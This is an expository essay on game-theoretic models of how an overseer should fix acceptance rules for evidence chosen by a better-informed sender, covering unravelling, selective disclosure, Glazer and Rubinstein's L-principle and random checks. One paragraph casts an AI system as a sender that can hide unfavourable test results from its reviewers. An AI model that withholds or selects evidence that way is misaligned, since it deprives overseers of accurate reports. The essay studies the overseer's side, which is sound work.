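# Fixing in advance what evidence to accept from a better-informed party

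## The overseer's problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Many decisions depend on facts that only an interested party knows. A drug company knows its trial results better than the regulator does, a litigant often knows what happened better than the judge, and the builder of an AI system knows more about its faults than the people who must approve its release. The informed party wants a favorable decision, but the deciding party wants to give one only when the facts justify it and has to work from whatever the informed party chooses to show. Economists have studied this problem with formal models since about 1980, and regulators, courts and scientific journals have developed working rules for it.

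A job application illustrates most of the problem. An applicant has letters from her last three employers, two warm and one cold, and sends only the warm ones. Nothing in them is false, and the prospective employer cannot see the third. Few applicants include unfavorable evidence, a point Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016) make in *Evidence Games* by asking readers to recall how many have ever enclosed a rejection letter. The prospective employer can judge the letters he receives for what they seem to be worth. Or he can announce in the advertisement that he will hire only people who send a good letter from each of their last three employers, and keep to that rule even when someone sends two superb letters and no third.

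In this example the employer is the *overseer*, the party who decides without knowing the facts. Economists also call this party the "listener", "receiver" or "principal". The applicant is the *sender*, the informed party who chooses what to show, also called the "speaker" or "agent". Her *type* is everything she knows that matters to the decision, including both how good she is at the work and which letters she has. Her letters may not reflect her ability, since an excellent worker whose last employer went bankrupt may have none. The letters are *hard evidence*, which she can withhold but cannot forge. The line in the advertisement is an *acceptance rule*, a list of the claims and evidence that lead to acceptance, which the overseer fixes before the sender speaks. An overseer has *commitment* if it must follow the announced rule even when it would later prefer another decision, and *discretion*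 if it decides after seeing the evidence, based on what it then believes.

### Talk, evidence and checks

An applicant who writes that she is hard-working has proved nothing, because a lazy applicant could write the same sentence just as easily. Economists call this cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative when different types of applicant want different things. For example, an applicant who would hate night shifts has a reason to say so. But when every type wants the job, every type will make whatever claim gets it. In their survey of the field, *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) conclude that in such settings a sender cannot credibly communicate anything without evidence.

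Hard evidence works differently because some types lack it. Ben-Porath and colleagues define what a piece of evidence proves by asking which types could have produced it. In their example, someone who plays a sonata proves that she can play the piano, since a non-player could not have done it. Banging on the keys proves nothing, because a good pianist can do that too. So a sender may be able to prove a fact when it is true but have no way to prove that it is false when it is false.

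Even solid evidence needs interpreting when an interested party has selected it. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, imagine an election with ten voters and a companion who knows all their views. He names three who support candidate A. If he is a friend making idle conversation, the names suggest that A is ahead, because a friend would pick typical voters. But the same names are weak support if he wants you to believe that A will win, since he could have found three supporters even if the other seven voters opposed her.

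The overseer may also be able to check the evidence itself. In Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), the merits of a request depend on two aspects, and the listener can check at most one. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe checking as a reversal of property rights over evidence, because the overseer can obtain it without the sender's agreement, though at a cost. If checking were free, the overseer would always check and the problem would disappear.

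### Unravelling

What the employer should conclude from a missing letter depends on which applicants leave letters out, which depends on what employers conclude. Game theorists handle this circularity with the idea of an *equilibrium*, a pair of plans, one for each side, that meets two conditions. Neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, and the overseer's beliefs fit what senders actually do. Some pairs of plans meet the first condition but are still odd. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) gives the example of a buyer who has resolved to ignore every report, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom excludes this case by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest on any report that arrives, expected or not.

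With that requirement in place, Milgrom and Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, found that, surprisingly, buyers should assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out. In Grossman's example, a seller of boxes of apples may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should infer that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said so. If he says nothing, they should infer that the box is empty.

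Suppose that applicants are worth 10, 20, 30 or 40 to an employer, in equal proportions, that each can either prove her exact worth or stay silent, and that the employer pays whatever he estimates an applicant to be worth. If all four types stayed silent, he would pay the average, 25. The applicants worth 30 and 40 would then do better by showing their proof. Only those worth 10 and 20 would remain silent, so the employer would pay a silent applicant 15. The applicants worth 20 would therefore show their proof as well, and the employer would correctly infer that anyone still silent is the worst type. Economists call this process *unravelling*. The employer's suspicion of silence is enough to produce it, without compulsory disclosure or an announced rule.

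Unravelling needs more than suspicion, though. Each type must also gain by separating itself from the types below, and a yes-or-no decision can remove that gain. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, considers an employer who cannot change the wage and can only hire or refuse. If the wage in the example above is 22 and nobody proves anything, the employer does best to hire everyone, because the average applicant is worth 25. The applicant worth 40 could prove it, but she already has the job. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and the employer hires the applicants worth 10 and 20 along with the rest. In a second equilibrium, he assumes the worst of anyone silent, the applicants worth 30 and 40 show their proof, and he hires only them. Which equilibrium a given employer ends up in may be a matter of habit.

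The other condition is that everyone knows the sender has evidence. Milgrom said explicitly that his result assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he suggested that a more realistic model would leave the buyer unsure how much data the salesman had. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) took up the related question of why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. In what is now called the Dye model, the sender has proof with some probability and otherwise has none, and the overseer cannot tell a sender who has no proof from one who is withholding it.

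Suppose there are eight applicants, two worth 10, two worth 20, two worth 30 and two worth 40, and one of each pair has proof of her worth. The four without proof have to stay silent, and together they are worth 100. The applicants who can prove they are worth 10 and 20 also stay silent. These six are worth 130 in total, so the employer pays each of them the average, about 21.7. The applicant with proof that she is worth 20 therefore does better by hiding it, while the one with proof that she is worth 30 does better by showing it.

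| Worth of applicant | Pay when everyone holds proof | Pay with proof, when half hold it | Pay without proof, when half hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 21.7 (stays silent) | 21.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 21.7 (stays silent) | 21.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 21.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 21.7 |

The weak applicants are *pooling* with the unlucky ones: different types show the same thing, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Good applicants without proof pay for it. The damage shrinks as evidence becomes more common. If nine applicants in ten hold proof, silence earns about 14.6 and only the 10s hide. Unravelling is thus the limit of a more general pattern, and an overseer who wants to know how much to read into silence has to ask how likely it is that the sender had something to show. (In some courtrooms the law forbids the inference altogether.)

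A sender who can hide bad results also has reason to act differently before any results exist. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a manager who cares only about today's share price and chooses between two projects. One makes the firm worth 4 for certain. The other makes it worth 6 or 0 with equal chances, an average of 3. If the market expects the safe project, it values the firm at 4 when she discloses nothing. She can then secretly take the gamble, disclose a 6 if she gets proof of it, and otherwise stay silent and still get a price of 4. If she has an even chance of getting proof, her expected price is 4.5. So the market cannot expect the safe project in equilibrium, even though it is the better project. More generally, Ben-Porath and colleagues show that in this model such incentives can cost a firm up to about half of its potential value.

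### Two errors and their costs

With a yes-or-no decision the overseer can go wrong by *false acceptance*, granting a request that it should refuse, or by *false rejection*, refusing one that it should grant. Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 paper turns this into a precise objective. A rule *f* assigns to each possible statement *s* a probability *f(s)* of acceptance. A sender of type *x* picks, from the statements open to that type, the one with the highest chance; call that chance α(*x*). If the overseer ought to accept type *x*, the probability of error is 1 − α(*x*). If it ought to refuse, the probability of error is α(*x*). The overseer then chooses the rule that minimises

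Σ *p(x)* · *c(x)* · (probability of error for type *x*),

where *p(x)* is how common the type is and *c(x)* is how much a mistake about it costs. The sender's own welfare does not enter the sum.

Glazer and Rubinstein illustrate this with a television producer who wants a guest with firm political views and does not mind which. A candidate is a hawk (probability 0.2), a dove (0.2), a pretender who can talk like either (0.3), or an ignoramus who can only keep quiet (0.3). If the producer hears dovish talk and only rules out the types that could not have produced it, he is left with doves at 0.2 and pretenders at 0.3. A pretender is more likely, so he refuses the candidate. He refuses hawkish talkers for the same reason and ends up refusing everyone, which is a mistake for hawks and doves, so his probability of error is 0.4. If he instead invites anyone who states a clear view, his only mistake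 is inviting the pretenders, and his probability of error is 0.3.

That ranking assumes that the two mistakes are equally harmful. If putting a pretender on air does twice the harm of missing a hawk or dove, the rule's expected harm is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for refusing everyone. Refusing everyone is the better policy whenever a false acceptance is more than a third more harmful than a false rejection. Two overseers who agree on every fact about the candidates can therefore need different rules if they weigh the mistakes differently.

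Whether the producer will still want to follow his rule after the candidate has spoken depends on the pretenders. If they all talk like doves, a producer who hears a dovish statement should break the rule. If they split evenly between the two acts, a dovish statement comes from a real dove with probability 4/7, and he is content to follow the rule. A rule is *credible* when some equilibrium of this kind supports it, so that the overseer would still want to follow it after the sender has spoken.

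### Who binds whom

Commitment has a second, probably better-known meaning in the literature on persuasion. In the model called Bayesian persuasion, the sender is the one who commits. For example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation before knowing what it will find, and must report the result whatever it is. Suppose that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and that the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, despite knowing that only half of those are guilty. In the cases of interest here, the overseer commits instead, and the sender, who already knows the facts, responds.

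The question is when an overseer gains by fixing in advance what evidence to accept, rather than judging each case as it arrives. Ben-Porath and colleagues measure the *value of commitment* strictly, by comparing the best binding rule with the best equilibrium under discretion. For the employer with the fixed wage of 22, the rule "no proof, no job" has no value by this measure, because one of his two equilibria already does as well. An employer in the other equilibrium might still benefit from the rule.

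In other cases, the gain from binding oneself can be very large. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider a sender whose type is a number from 1 to 1,000 and an overseer who scores only by naming that number exactly. The sender wants the overseer to name as high a number as possible. Every type can prove itself except 1,000, which is twice as likely as any other. Under discretion, the overseer answers silence with 1,000, the likeliest type, so every type stays silent and the overseer is right with probability 2/1001. If it binds itself to answer silence with 0, every type that has proof shows it, and the overseer is right with probability 999/1001. It is then certain to be wrong about type 1,000, and would want to change its answer as soon as the sender stayed silent. For a yes-or-no choice, however, theorists have proved under fairly general conditions that an overseer who binds itself does no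 better than in the best equilibrium under discretion. Real overseers who face yes-or-no choices still bind themselves, which suggests either that they are mistaken or that the conditions fail in practice.

When the request concerns an AI system, the sender can be the developer, showing test results to a regulator, a customer or an outside evaluator; a team inside the company, asking the company's own reviewers for permission to train or release a model; or the AI system itself, submitting code or a research result for a person to accept. Saying that the system "knows" a fact need only mean here that its output can depend on that fact. Dye's difficulty arises with all three senders. A reviewer who sees no result for a test often cannot tell whether nobody ran it or somebody ran it and disliked the result.

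## A listener who can be shown only two facts out of five

An overseer often doesn't have time to examine all of the sender's evidence. A job interview lasts an hour and a court brief has a page limit, so the sender has to choose what to show, and the overseer has to decide which choices count as convincing. Glazer and Rubinstein give a small example in their 2006 paper. Five facts bear on a request. Each is favorable with probability one half, independently of the others, and the overseer should accept if at least three are favorable. The sender knows all five but can show at most two favorable ones.

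That makes 32 equally likely types, one for each combination of favorable and unfavorable facts. The overseer should accept the half with at least three favorable facts. Ten of these types have three, five have four, and one has all five. If the sender could show three facts, the overseer would demand three favorable ones and never make a mistake. With only two, some mistakes are unavoidable, because two favorable facts don't prove there is a third.

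The obvious rule is to accept anyone who shows two favorable facts. Every deserving type can do that, but so can the ten types with exactly two, so the probability of error is 10/32. If the overseer instead numbers the facts from 1 to 5 and accepts only two neighboring favorable facts, such as 2 and 3, the probability of error falls to 5/32, even though facts 1 and 3 are just as good evidence as facts 2 and 3. This rule wrongly accepts only four of the ten types with exactly two favorable facts, and it wrongly rejects only one deserving type, the one whose favorable facts are 1, 3 and 5.

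The overseer does better still by dividing the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and accepting only a pair of favorable facts from the same group. With only two groups, anyone with three favorable facts must have at least two in the same group, so the overseer never refuses a deserving type. Its only mistakes are accepting the four types whose favorable facts are exactly 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

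| What the overseer accepts | False acceptances (types out of 32) | False rejections (types out of 32) | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 16 | 16/32 |
| Any two favorable facts | 10 | 0 | 10/32 |
| Two neighboring facts | 4 | 1 | 5/32 |
| Two facts from the same group | 4 | 0 | 4/32 |

The restriction works because deserving senders have more pairs to choose from. A sender with exactly two favorable facts has only one pair to show, so she has no alternative if the overseer rejects it. A sender with three favorable facts has three pairs and can switch to another. The grouping rule rejects six of the ten possible pairs and still leaves every deserving type at least one that the overseer accepts. Rejecting a seventh would cause more errors than it prevents. For example, if the overseer also rejected the pair of facts 4 and 5, it would avoid one false acceptance but turn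 away three deserving types, those whose favorable facts are 4, 5 and one other.

All this depends on the sender knowing the rule beforehand. A sender whose favorable facts are 1, 2 and 4 has to know to show 1 and 2. If the overseer applied the grouping rule without announcing it, and senders picked two of their favorable facts at random, the error would be about 13.6/32, worse than accepting any two.

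Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that such a rule will seem natural when the facts already fall into groups. If the facts are the opinions of Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, citing two people of the same gender is more persuasive than citing a man and a woman, even though gender has nothing to do with the question. Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, notes that every optimal rule for this example treats some equally good pairs differently. An overseer that had to treat all pairs alike would do best to accept every pair, but would still make two and a half times as many mistakes as one using an optimal rule.

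These counts treat the two errors as equally harmful. The grouping rule's only errors are false acceptances, so a more cautious overseer should tighten it. If a false acceptance does between two and five times as much harm as a false rejection, the best rule accepts only two separate pairs, such as 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, and makes two false acceptances and four false rejections. If a false acceptance does more than seven times as much harm, the overseer should refuse everyone.

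### The model and the L-principle

In the general model, *X* is the set of types and *p(x)* is the probability of type *x*. The set *A* contains the types that the overseer should accept, and *R* contains the rest. A sender of type *x* makes exactly one statement from the set σ(*x*), and a statement can include several facts. In the example, a sender with favorable facts 1, 2 and 4 can show any one or two of them, or none.

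As before, *f(s)* is the probability that the overseer accepts after statement *s*, and α(*x*) is the highest probability of acceptance that type *x* can get. The probability of error for type *x*, μ(*x*), is 1 − α(*x*) if *x* is in *A* and α(*x*) if *x* is in *R*. The overseer wants to minimize Σ *p(x)* μ(*x*).

Glazer and Rubinstein find a lower limit on this sum with what they call the L-principle. Take a deserving type *x* and a set *T* of undeserving types, such that every statement open to *x* is also open to some member of *T*. Then under any acceptance rule,

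μ(*x*) + Σ μ(*t*) ≥ 1, where the sum runs over all *t* in *T*.

To prove it, let *s* be the statement that gives *x* its best chance of being accepted, so that *f(s)* = α(*x*). Some type *t* in *T* can also make statement *s*, so α(*t*) is at least α(*x*). The error for *t* is α(*t*), because *t* is undeserving, and the error for *x* is 1 − α(*x*). These two errors sum to at least 1, and the errors for the other members of *T* cannot be negative. The overseer cannot accept *x* without also accepting an undeserving type that can make the same statement.

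In the five-fact example, let *x* be the type with favorable facts 1, 2 and 3. Anything it can show is also open to one of the three types whose favorable facts are exactly 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The errors for these four types therefore sum to at least 1. There is an inequality like this for each of the ten types with exactly three favorable facts. Add them all up, and write *a* for the total error over the types with three favorable facts and *b* for the total over the types with two. Each type with two appears in three of the inequalities, because any of three other facts could complete the trio. So

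*a* + 3*b* ≥ 10.

If the overseer accepts each statement either always or never, *a* and *b* are whole numbers. If *b* is 4, *a* can be 0; if *b* is 3, *a* must be at least 1; and if *b* is 2, *a* must be at least 4. The total is never below 4, so no such rule can beat the grouping rule.

In another of the paper's examples, a sender wants to show that her average performance on two tasks is above the population's average, but she can show only one result. Let *x₁* and *x₂* be the shares of the population she outperformed on each task, independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The overseer should accept if *x₁* + *x₂* is at least 1. If a deserving type shares its first result with one undeserving type and its second with another, the three points form an L when plotted, which suits the principle's name.

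An overseer who took each result at face value would accept anything above one half and be wrong with probability 1/4. The bar has to be higher because the sender shows her better result. If the overseer sets it at some value *t* above one half, the probability of a false acceptance is (1 − *t*)² and the probability of a false rejection is (2*t* − 1)²/2. The sum is smallest at *t* = 2/3, where it equals 1/6, and by the L-principle no other rule does better.

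Sometimes the best rule ignores most of the evidence. In a third example, three numbers are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the sender can reveal one, and the overseer should accept if at least two are above 0.5. If the overseer accepts whenever the sender reveals a number above 0.5, it is wrong when exactly one number is that high, which has probability 3/8. If it instead chooses one of the three numbers in advance and accepts only when the sender shows that this number is above 0.5, whether it is 0.6 or 0.9, it is wrong with probability 1/4. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better.

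### Finding the best rule

An overseer might also accept some statements by lottery, say with probability one half. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that this never helps. Their proof starts with the lowest acceptance probability in the rule that is neither 0 nor 1, and the types whose best chance of acceptance is that probability. If the deserving among them are at least as common as the undeserving, the overseer can raise the probability to the next higher value in the rule, or to 1 if there is none, without increasing its total error. Otherwise it can lower the probability to 0 without increasing the error. Each step removes one intermediate probability, so repeating it leaves a rule that has no lotteries and does at least as well.

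The best rule is then the solution of an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. The overseer chooses which errors to tolerate:

minimise Σ *p(x)* μ(*x*), with every μ(*x*) equal to 0 or 1, and μ(*x*) + Σ μ(*t*) ≥ 1 for every pair (*x*, *T*) to which the L-principle applies.

To turn the solution into an acceptance rule, the overseer accepts a statement if some deserving type with μ = 0 can make it and every undeserving type that can make it has μ = 1. Each deserving type with μ = 0 can make such a statement. Otherwise, every statement it can make would also be available to some undeserving type with μ = 0, which would violate a constraint.

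Without the whole-number requirement, the inequality for the five facts would allow a total error of 10/3 instead of 4. An overseer that only decides whether to accept cannot achieve 10/3, but in Sher's model it could by responding to the sender's claim with an unpredictable request for evidence.

For five facts, a computer can try all 1,024 ways of accepting or refusing the ten pairs. But each additional statement doubles the number of rules, and *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) shows that no shortcut is likely to work in general. The paper scores a rule by the probability that the overseer decides correctly. An overseer that ignores all evidence, and accepts or refuses everyone according to which types are more common, is right at least half the time, so it always scores at least half as much as the best rule. The paper proves that guaranteeing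 any fixed improvement on this factor of two is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would also solve a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

This result concerns the worst case, and many problems are easier. If no type has more than two statements available, Hoefer and colleagues have a fast method that comes within a factor of 1.1 of the best score. Sher identifies a condition, which he calls *foresight*, under which a fast method finds the best rule exactly. Each deserving type must have a piece of evidence that is hardest to imitate, meaning that any undeserving type that can produce it can also produce everything else the deserving type could show. The overseer then knows what to ask each deserving type for. The five-fact example doesn't meet this condition. For the type with favorable facts 1, 2 and 3, no pair is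 hardest to imitate, because a different undeserving type holds each pair.

Judging case by case would not make the overseer's problem easier. Hoefer and colleagues give a fast method for finding an equilibrium when the overseer doesn't commit to a rule, but that equilibrium may not be a good one. Finding the best equilibrium is as hard as finding the best rule, because both give the overseer the same score.

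### Whether the overseer would keep to its rule

That equivalence is the paper's main result about commitment. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule is credible when there are finitely many types and the overseer can only accept or refuse. A rule is credible if, in some equilibrium, the overseer follows it without being bound to.

The television producer example shows why this is not obvious. The producer's best rule is to invite anyone who states a clear view, but it is credible only if some pretenders talk like hawks and others like doves. He is willing to follow the rule as long as between one third and two thirds of them talk like doves, so the even split that Glazer and Rubinstein describe as a knife-edge condition is not required. But the pretenders have no incentive to divide in those proportions, because both kinds of talk get them invited.

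To prove that a suitable split always exists, Glazer and Rubinstein imagine a river. The types are groups of people who want to cross, and the statements are bridges, each of which only some groups can use. A guard who cannot tell people apart chooses which bridges to open. He wants to maximize the number of welcome people who cross minus the number of unwelcome people who do. His policy is credible only if people can spread themselves across the bridges so that no open bridge carries more unwelcome people than welcome ones.

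Suppose that one open bridge carries too many unwelcome people. Some of them can be moved to other open bridges that they can use and where welcome people are in the majority, if necessary through a chain of such moves. If there is always room, the imbalance disappears. Otherwise, some set of open bridges carries more unwelcome people than welcome ones in total, and the unwelcome people on it have no other open bridge to use. The guard would then do better to close the whole set, so his original policy was not optimal. A mirror-image argument covers closed bridges where too many welcome people are waiting.

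In the five-fact example, the grouping rule does not depend on such a delicate balance. Suppose that senders know the rule and show an acceptable pair if they have one. At least two deserving types then show facts 1 and 2, because those with favorable facts 1, 2 and 4 or 1, 2 and 5 have no other acceptable pair. Only one undeserving type shows facts 1 and 2, so the overseer is right to accept them. If a sender shows facts 1 and 4, the overseer can infer that the sender has no acceptable pair, and is right to refuse. Once everyone expects the rule, nobody gains by departing from it, even though it looks arbitrary.

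The same reasoning also supports worse outcomes. If everyone expects the overseer to accept any two favorable facts, and senders choose at random among their pairs, then 8 in 13 of those who show a given pair are deserving, so the overseer is right to accept and its error stays at 10/32. In another equilibrium, every sender stays silent and the overseer refuses them all, with an error of 16/32. Hoefer and colleagues prove that in general the overseer's score in the worst equilibrium can be as little as half its score in the best. Because the best rule is credible, the overseer does not need to bind itself to get the best outcome, but it may still need to announce the rule so that senders know which equilibrium to play.

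Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested a related game in the laboratory, but the receiver could not commit to a rule in advance. Some of their 540 student participants played a version in which the sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, made a claim about both and revealed one. In one treatment, the receiver earned a point for accepting when the cards totalled at least 11 and for refusing when they did not. If the receiver could commit, the best rule would be to accept when the revealed card is 7 or higher, which is correct for 66 of the 81 possible hands. Always refusing is correct for 45.

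The game also has an equilibrium in which receivers refuse everyone. In it, senders with good hands reveal their lower card and those with bad hands reveal their higher one, so even a high card suggests a bad hand. When the students played, however, senders almost always revealed their higher card, and receivers mostly accepted when it was high enough. Receivers earned significantly more than in a version without evidence. Given how senders actually behaved, a receiver could do little better than to follow the best rule under commitment and also require the sender to claim a good hand.

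This suggests that people can find a good equilibrium without an announcement when the best rule is intuitive, such as treating a high card as more persuasive than a low one. The experiment is weaker evidence about rules that rely on an arbitrary grouping, because few people would guess that facts 1 and 2 are more persuasive than facts 1 and 4.

### A third possible decision

Glazer and Rubinstein also show that the credibility result can fail when the overseer has three options. Their abstract example fits an employer who can offer a senior post, a junior post or nothing. The applicant is suited to the senior post with probability 0.4 and to the junior post with probability 0.6. Both types prefer the senior post to the junior one, and the junior one to nothing. An applicant suited to the junior post has a document that proves it, which she can show or hide. An applicant suited to the senior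 post has nothing to show. The employer gains 1 by offering the right post, loses 1 by offering the wrong one, and gets 0 if he offers nothing.

The best rule without lotteries is to offer the junior post to anyone who shows the document and nothing to anyone else. Junior applicants then show it, since they prefer a junior post to none. The employer places all of them correctly and turns away all the senior applicants, so he earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average.

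This rule is not credible. If all junior applicants show the document, anyone without it must be suited to the senior post, and the employer will want to offer it to her. But if junior applicants expect that, they will hide the document. Under discretion, so many of them hide it that the employer can do no better than offer everyone the junior post, which earns him 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Every equilibrium gives him the same payoff. Commitment therefore raises his payoff by 0.4, but it leaves the senior applicants with no chance of a job.

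Lotteries also help here, though they are useless when the overseer can only accept or refuse. Suppose applicants value the senior post at 2, the junior post at 1 and no job at 0. The employer can promise anyone without the document the senior post with probability one half and no job otherwise. Junior applicants are still willing to show the document, and the employer earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

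Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, explains why both results fail together. Both hold whenever the overseer's payoff is a concave function of the sender's, even if the overseer has more than two decisions to choose from. Concavity means roughly that if the sender is indifferent between a sure outcome and a gamble between a better and a worse one, the overseer does not prefer the gamble. With only two decisions there is no outcome in between, so the condition always holds. The employer's payoffs violate it when the applicant is senior. Offering her the junior post gives him a payoff of −1, while an even gamble between the senior post and nothing gives him 0.5. Glazer and Rubinstein had left open how far their credibility result extends, and Vohra, Espinosa and Ray (2021), in *A Principal-Agent Relationship with No Advantage to Commitment*, and Hancart (2025),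 in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, have since given other general conditions under which commitment adds nothing.

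## An employer who can check one reference

An applicant who sends letters chooses which ones the employer reads. Suppose she instead describes her last two jobs and gives him two telephone numbers, but he has time for only one thorough conversation. She can say whatever she likes, but the employer can test part of her account, and he decides which part. Glazer and Rubinstein study this arrangement in their 2004 paper. An acceptance rule must now specify what the sender may say, which aspect of her case the overseer checks after each statement (perhaps chosen by lottery), and whether he accepts given the result.

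In this model a check is free and never errs, but the overseer can make only one. If he catches the sender lying, he can refuse her but not punish her. An undeserving sender always claims to be deserving, because she would also be refused if she told the truth.

Suppose the two results between 0 and 1 in the earlier example come from the applicant's two jobs, and the employer should hire her if they sum to at least 1. If he ignores what she says, his best option is to call the first employer and hire her if that result is at least 1/2. He is then wrong with probability 1/4. If he instead asks her to name a job in which her result was at least 2/3, and hires her only if that employer confirms it, that probability falls to 1/6, the same as when she could show him one result herself.

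He could also ask for both results, call one employer at random, and hire her if the answer matches her report. A deserving applicant would tell the truth and always get the job. But an undeserving one could report one result truthfully, inflate the other to 1, and be hired half the time. Since half of all applicants are undeserving, the probability of error is again 1/4.

Glazer and Rubinstein use the L-principle, which also holds for random checks, to prove that no rule has an error below 1/6. If a deserving applicant's results are both at most 2/3, lowering either one by 1/3 gives an undeserving applicant who shares the other result, so the errors for these three types sum to at least 1. Such trios fill three triangles, each of area 1/18, and account for an error of at least 1/18. Two similar families of trios fill six more triangles of the same size and bring the total to at least 3/18,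 or 1/6.

### When an unpredictable check helps

Now suppose the case has three aspects, each favorable with probability one half, and the overseer should accept if at least two are favorable. In the previous section, the sender could reveal one of three such facts, and the best rule was wrong with probability 1/4. An overseer who makes the check himself, but predictably, can do no better. For example, he might accept anyone who directs him to a favorable result on aspect 1 or aspect 2. Every deserving type can do that, but so can two undeserving types out of eight, those whose only favorable aspect is 1 or 2.

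A random check reduces the error to 3/16. The overseer asks the sender to name two favorable aspects, tosses a coin to choose which one to check, and accepts if it is favorable. Deserving senders always pass, and senders with no favorable aspect never do. A sender with a single favorable aspect must also name an unfavorable one, so she passes only if the coin picks the favorable one. Three of the eight types have a single favorable aspect, and each passes half the time, so the rule makes an average of 1.5 errors per eight types.

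The advantage can be larger when a single fact is useless by itself. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, the police hold a suspect on the word of two witnesses, and his lawyer claims that their testimonies conflict. The judge wants to release the suspect only if they conflict, but can investigate only one witness. Suppose each witness independently gave one of ten versions of events, all equally likely. The testimonies agree in 10 of the 100 possible combinations. Learning what one witness said doesn't help the judge work out whether the other said the same.

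If the judge releases every suspect, he is wrong in those 10 combinations. The best predictable rule is wrong in 9. He does better if he makes the lawyer state what each witness said and then checks one witness at random. If both witnesses gave version 4, the lawyer has to claim something like "version 4 and version 7", and the judge has an even chance of picking the witness she has misreported. Each of the 10 combinations then counts as half an error, so he is wrong in 5 combinations out of 100.

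This works because the sender has to commit to a complete story before she knows which part the overseer will test. A true story passes any check, but an undeserving sender has to include at least one false part to justify acceptance. If the judge named the witness before the lawyer spoke, the lawyer could tell the truth about that witness and lie about the other. Lotteries help here because they let the overseer hide which evidence he will check. They were useless in the previous section, where he could only randomize whether to accept a piece of evidence.

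Random checking is not always worthwhile. If the lawyer's problem is reversed, so that the judge should accept only when the two testimonies agree, 90 of the 100 combinations are undeserving. A random check would let each of them through half the time, causing 45 errors. The judge does best to refuse everyone, because he then errs only on the 10 deserving combinations. And when a high value on either aspect is a sign that the request is justified, as in the employer's problem, the best rule can be a predictable demand for one high value. Glazer and Rubinstein prove this for two aspects whose values are uniformly distributed, provided that raising a value never makes a request less deserving and that the set of undeserving types is convex (it contains every point on the line between any two of its members).

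### The coin-toss rule

For two aspects and finitely many types, one simple form of rule is always enough. The overseer asks the sender to describe her type in full. He refuses some descriptions outright, and for the rest he tosses a fair coin. Her description determines whether each side of the coin means "refuse", "check aspect 1" or "check aspect 2". If he checks an aspect, he accepts if and only if her claim about it is true.

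Both sides of the coin may carry the same label, as they do in the employer's problem, where the toss makes no difference. The judge's coin has a different witness on each side. Sometimes the overseer needs a coin with "refuse" on one side. Glazer and Rubinstein construct a problem in which every optimal rule refuses at least one deserving type half the time.

The rule comes from minimizing the total error subject to the L-principle's inequalities. Unlike the whole-number problem in the previous section, this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. A result by Noga Alon implies that some solution uses only the error probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1, so a fair coin provides all the randomness the overseer needs.

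With two aspects, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. Let δ be the probability that the request is justified. If the overseer refuses everyone, his error is δ. If he checks one aspect at random, deserving senders always pass and undeserving ones pass at most half the time, so his error is at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these two numbers is at most 1/3, with equality only when δ = 1/3. The reversed testimony problem with three versions instead of ten reaches this limit.

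The guarantee weakens quickly under other assumptions. All of the random check's errors are false acceptances, so if a false acceptance does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, the same argument only limits the expected harm to 5/6 of the harm of a false rejection. A lie is also harder to catch when there are more aspects to check. If only one of ten is false, a single random check misses it nine times in ten.

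Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that the coin-toss rule is credible. If lawyers with a bad case are equally likely to misreport either witness, the judge has no reason to prefer one check to the other, so he is willing to toss the coin. But he would be just as willing to call the first witness every time, and if he did, lawyers would learn to misreport the second. So although the overseer never has to act against his own judgment, he may need discipline to keep choosing at random. Glazer and Rubinstein do not regard credibility as a crucial test of a rule, since an overseer may keep to one for outside reasons, such as his reputation.

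### When each check costs something

Many overseers can check as much as they like but have to pay for it. Townsend began the study of this problem in 1979. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) recounts that he analyzed loans in which it is costly to verify the borrower's return, and that in 1987 Border and Sobel worked out how to choose payments and audit probabilities together so that people do not under-report their wealth. These models have one informed party and allow payments.

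In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study how an overseer should allocate a prize among several candidates without using payments. The overseer might be an employer with one job at a fixed salary, or a government with one hospital to place in one of several towns. Every candidate wants the prize, and only the candidate knows how much the overseer would gain by choosing her, but the overseer can pay to find out.

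They prove that the best rule has a favored agent and a threshold. The overseer subtracts the cost of checking each agent's claim from the value she claims, which leaves a net value. If no other agent's net value is above the threshold, the favored agent gets the prize without a check. Otherwise, the overseer checks the agent with the highest net value and gives her the prize if her claim is true. Every optimal rule is essentially of this kind or a lottery over such rules. The original proof is long, but *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) gives a simple proof that the optimal rule uses a threshold.

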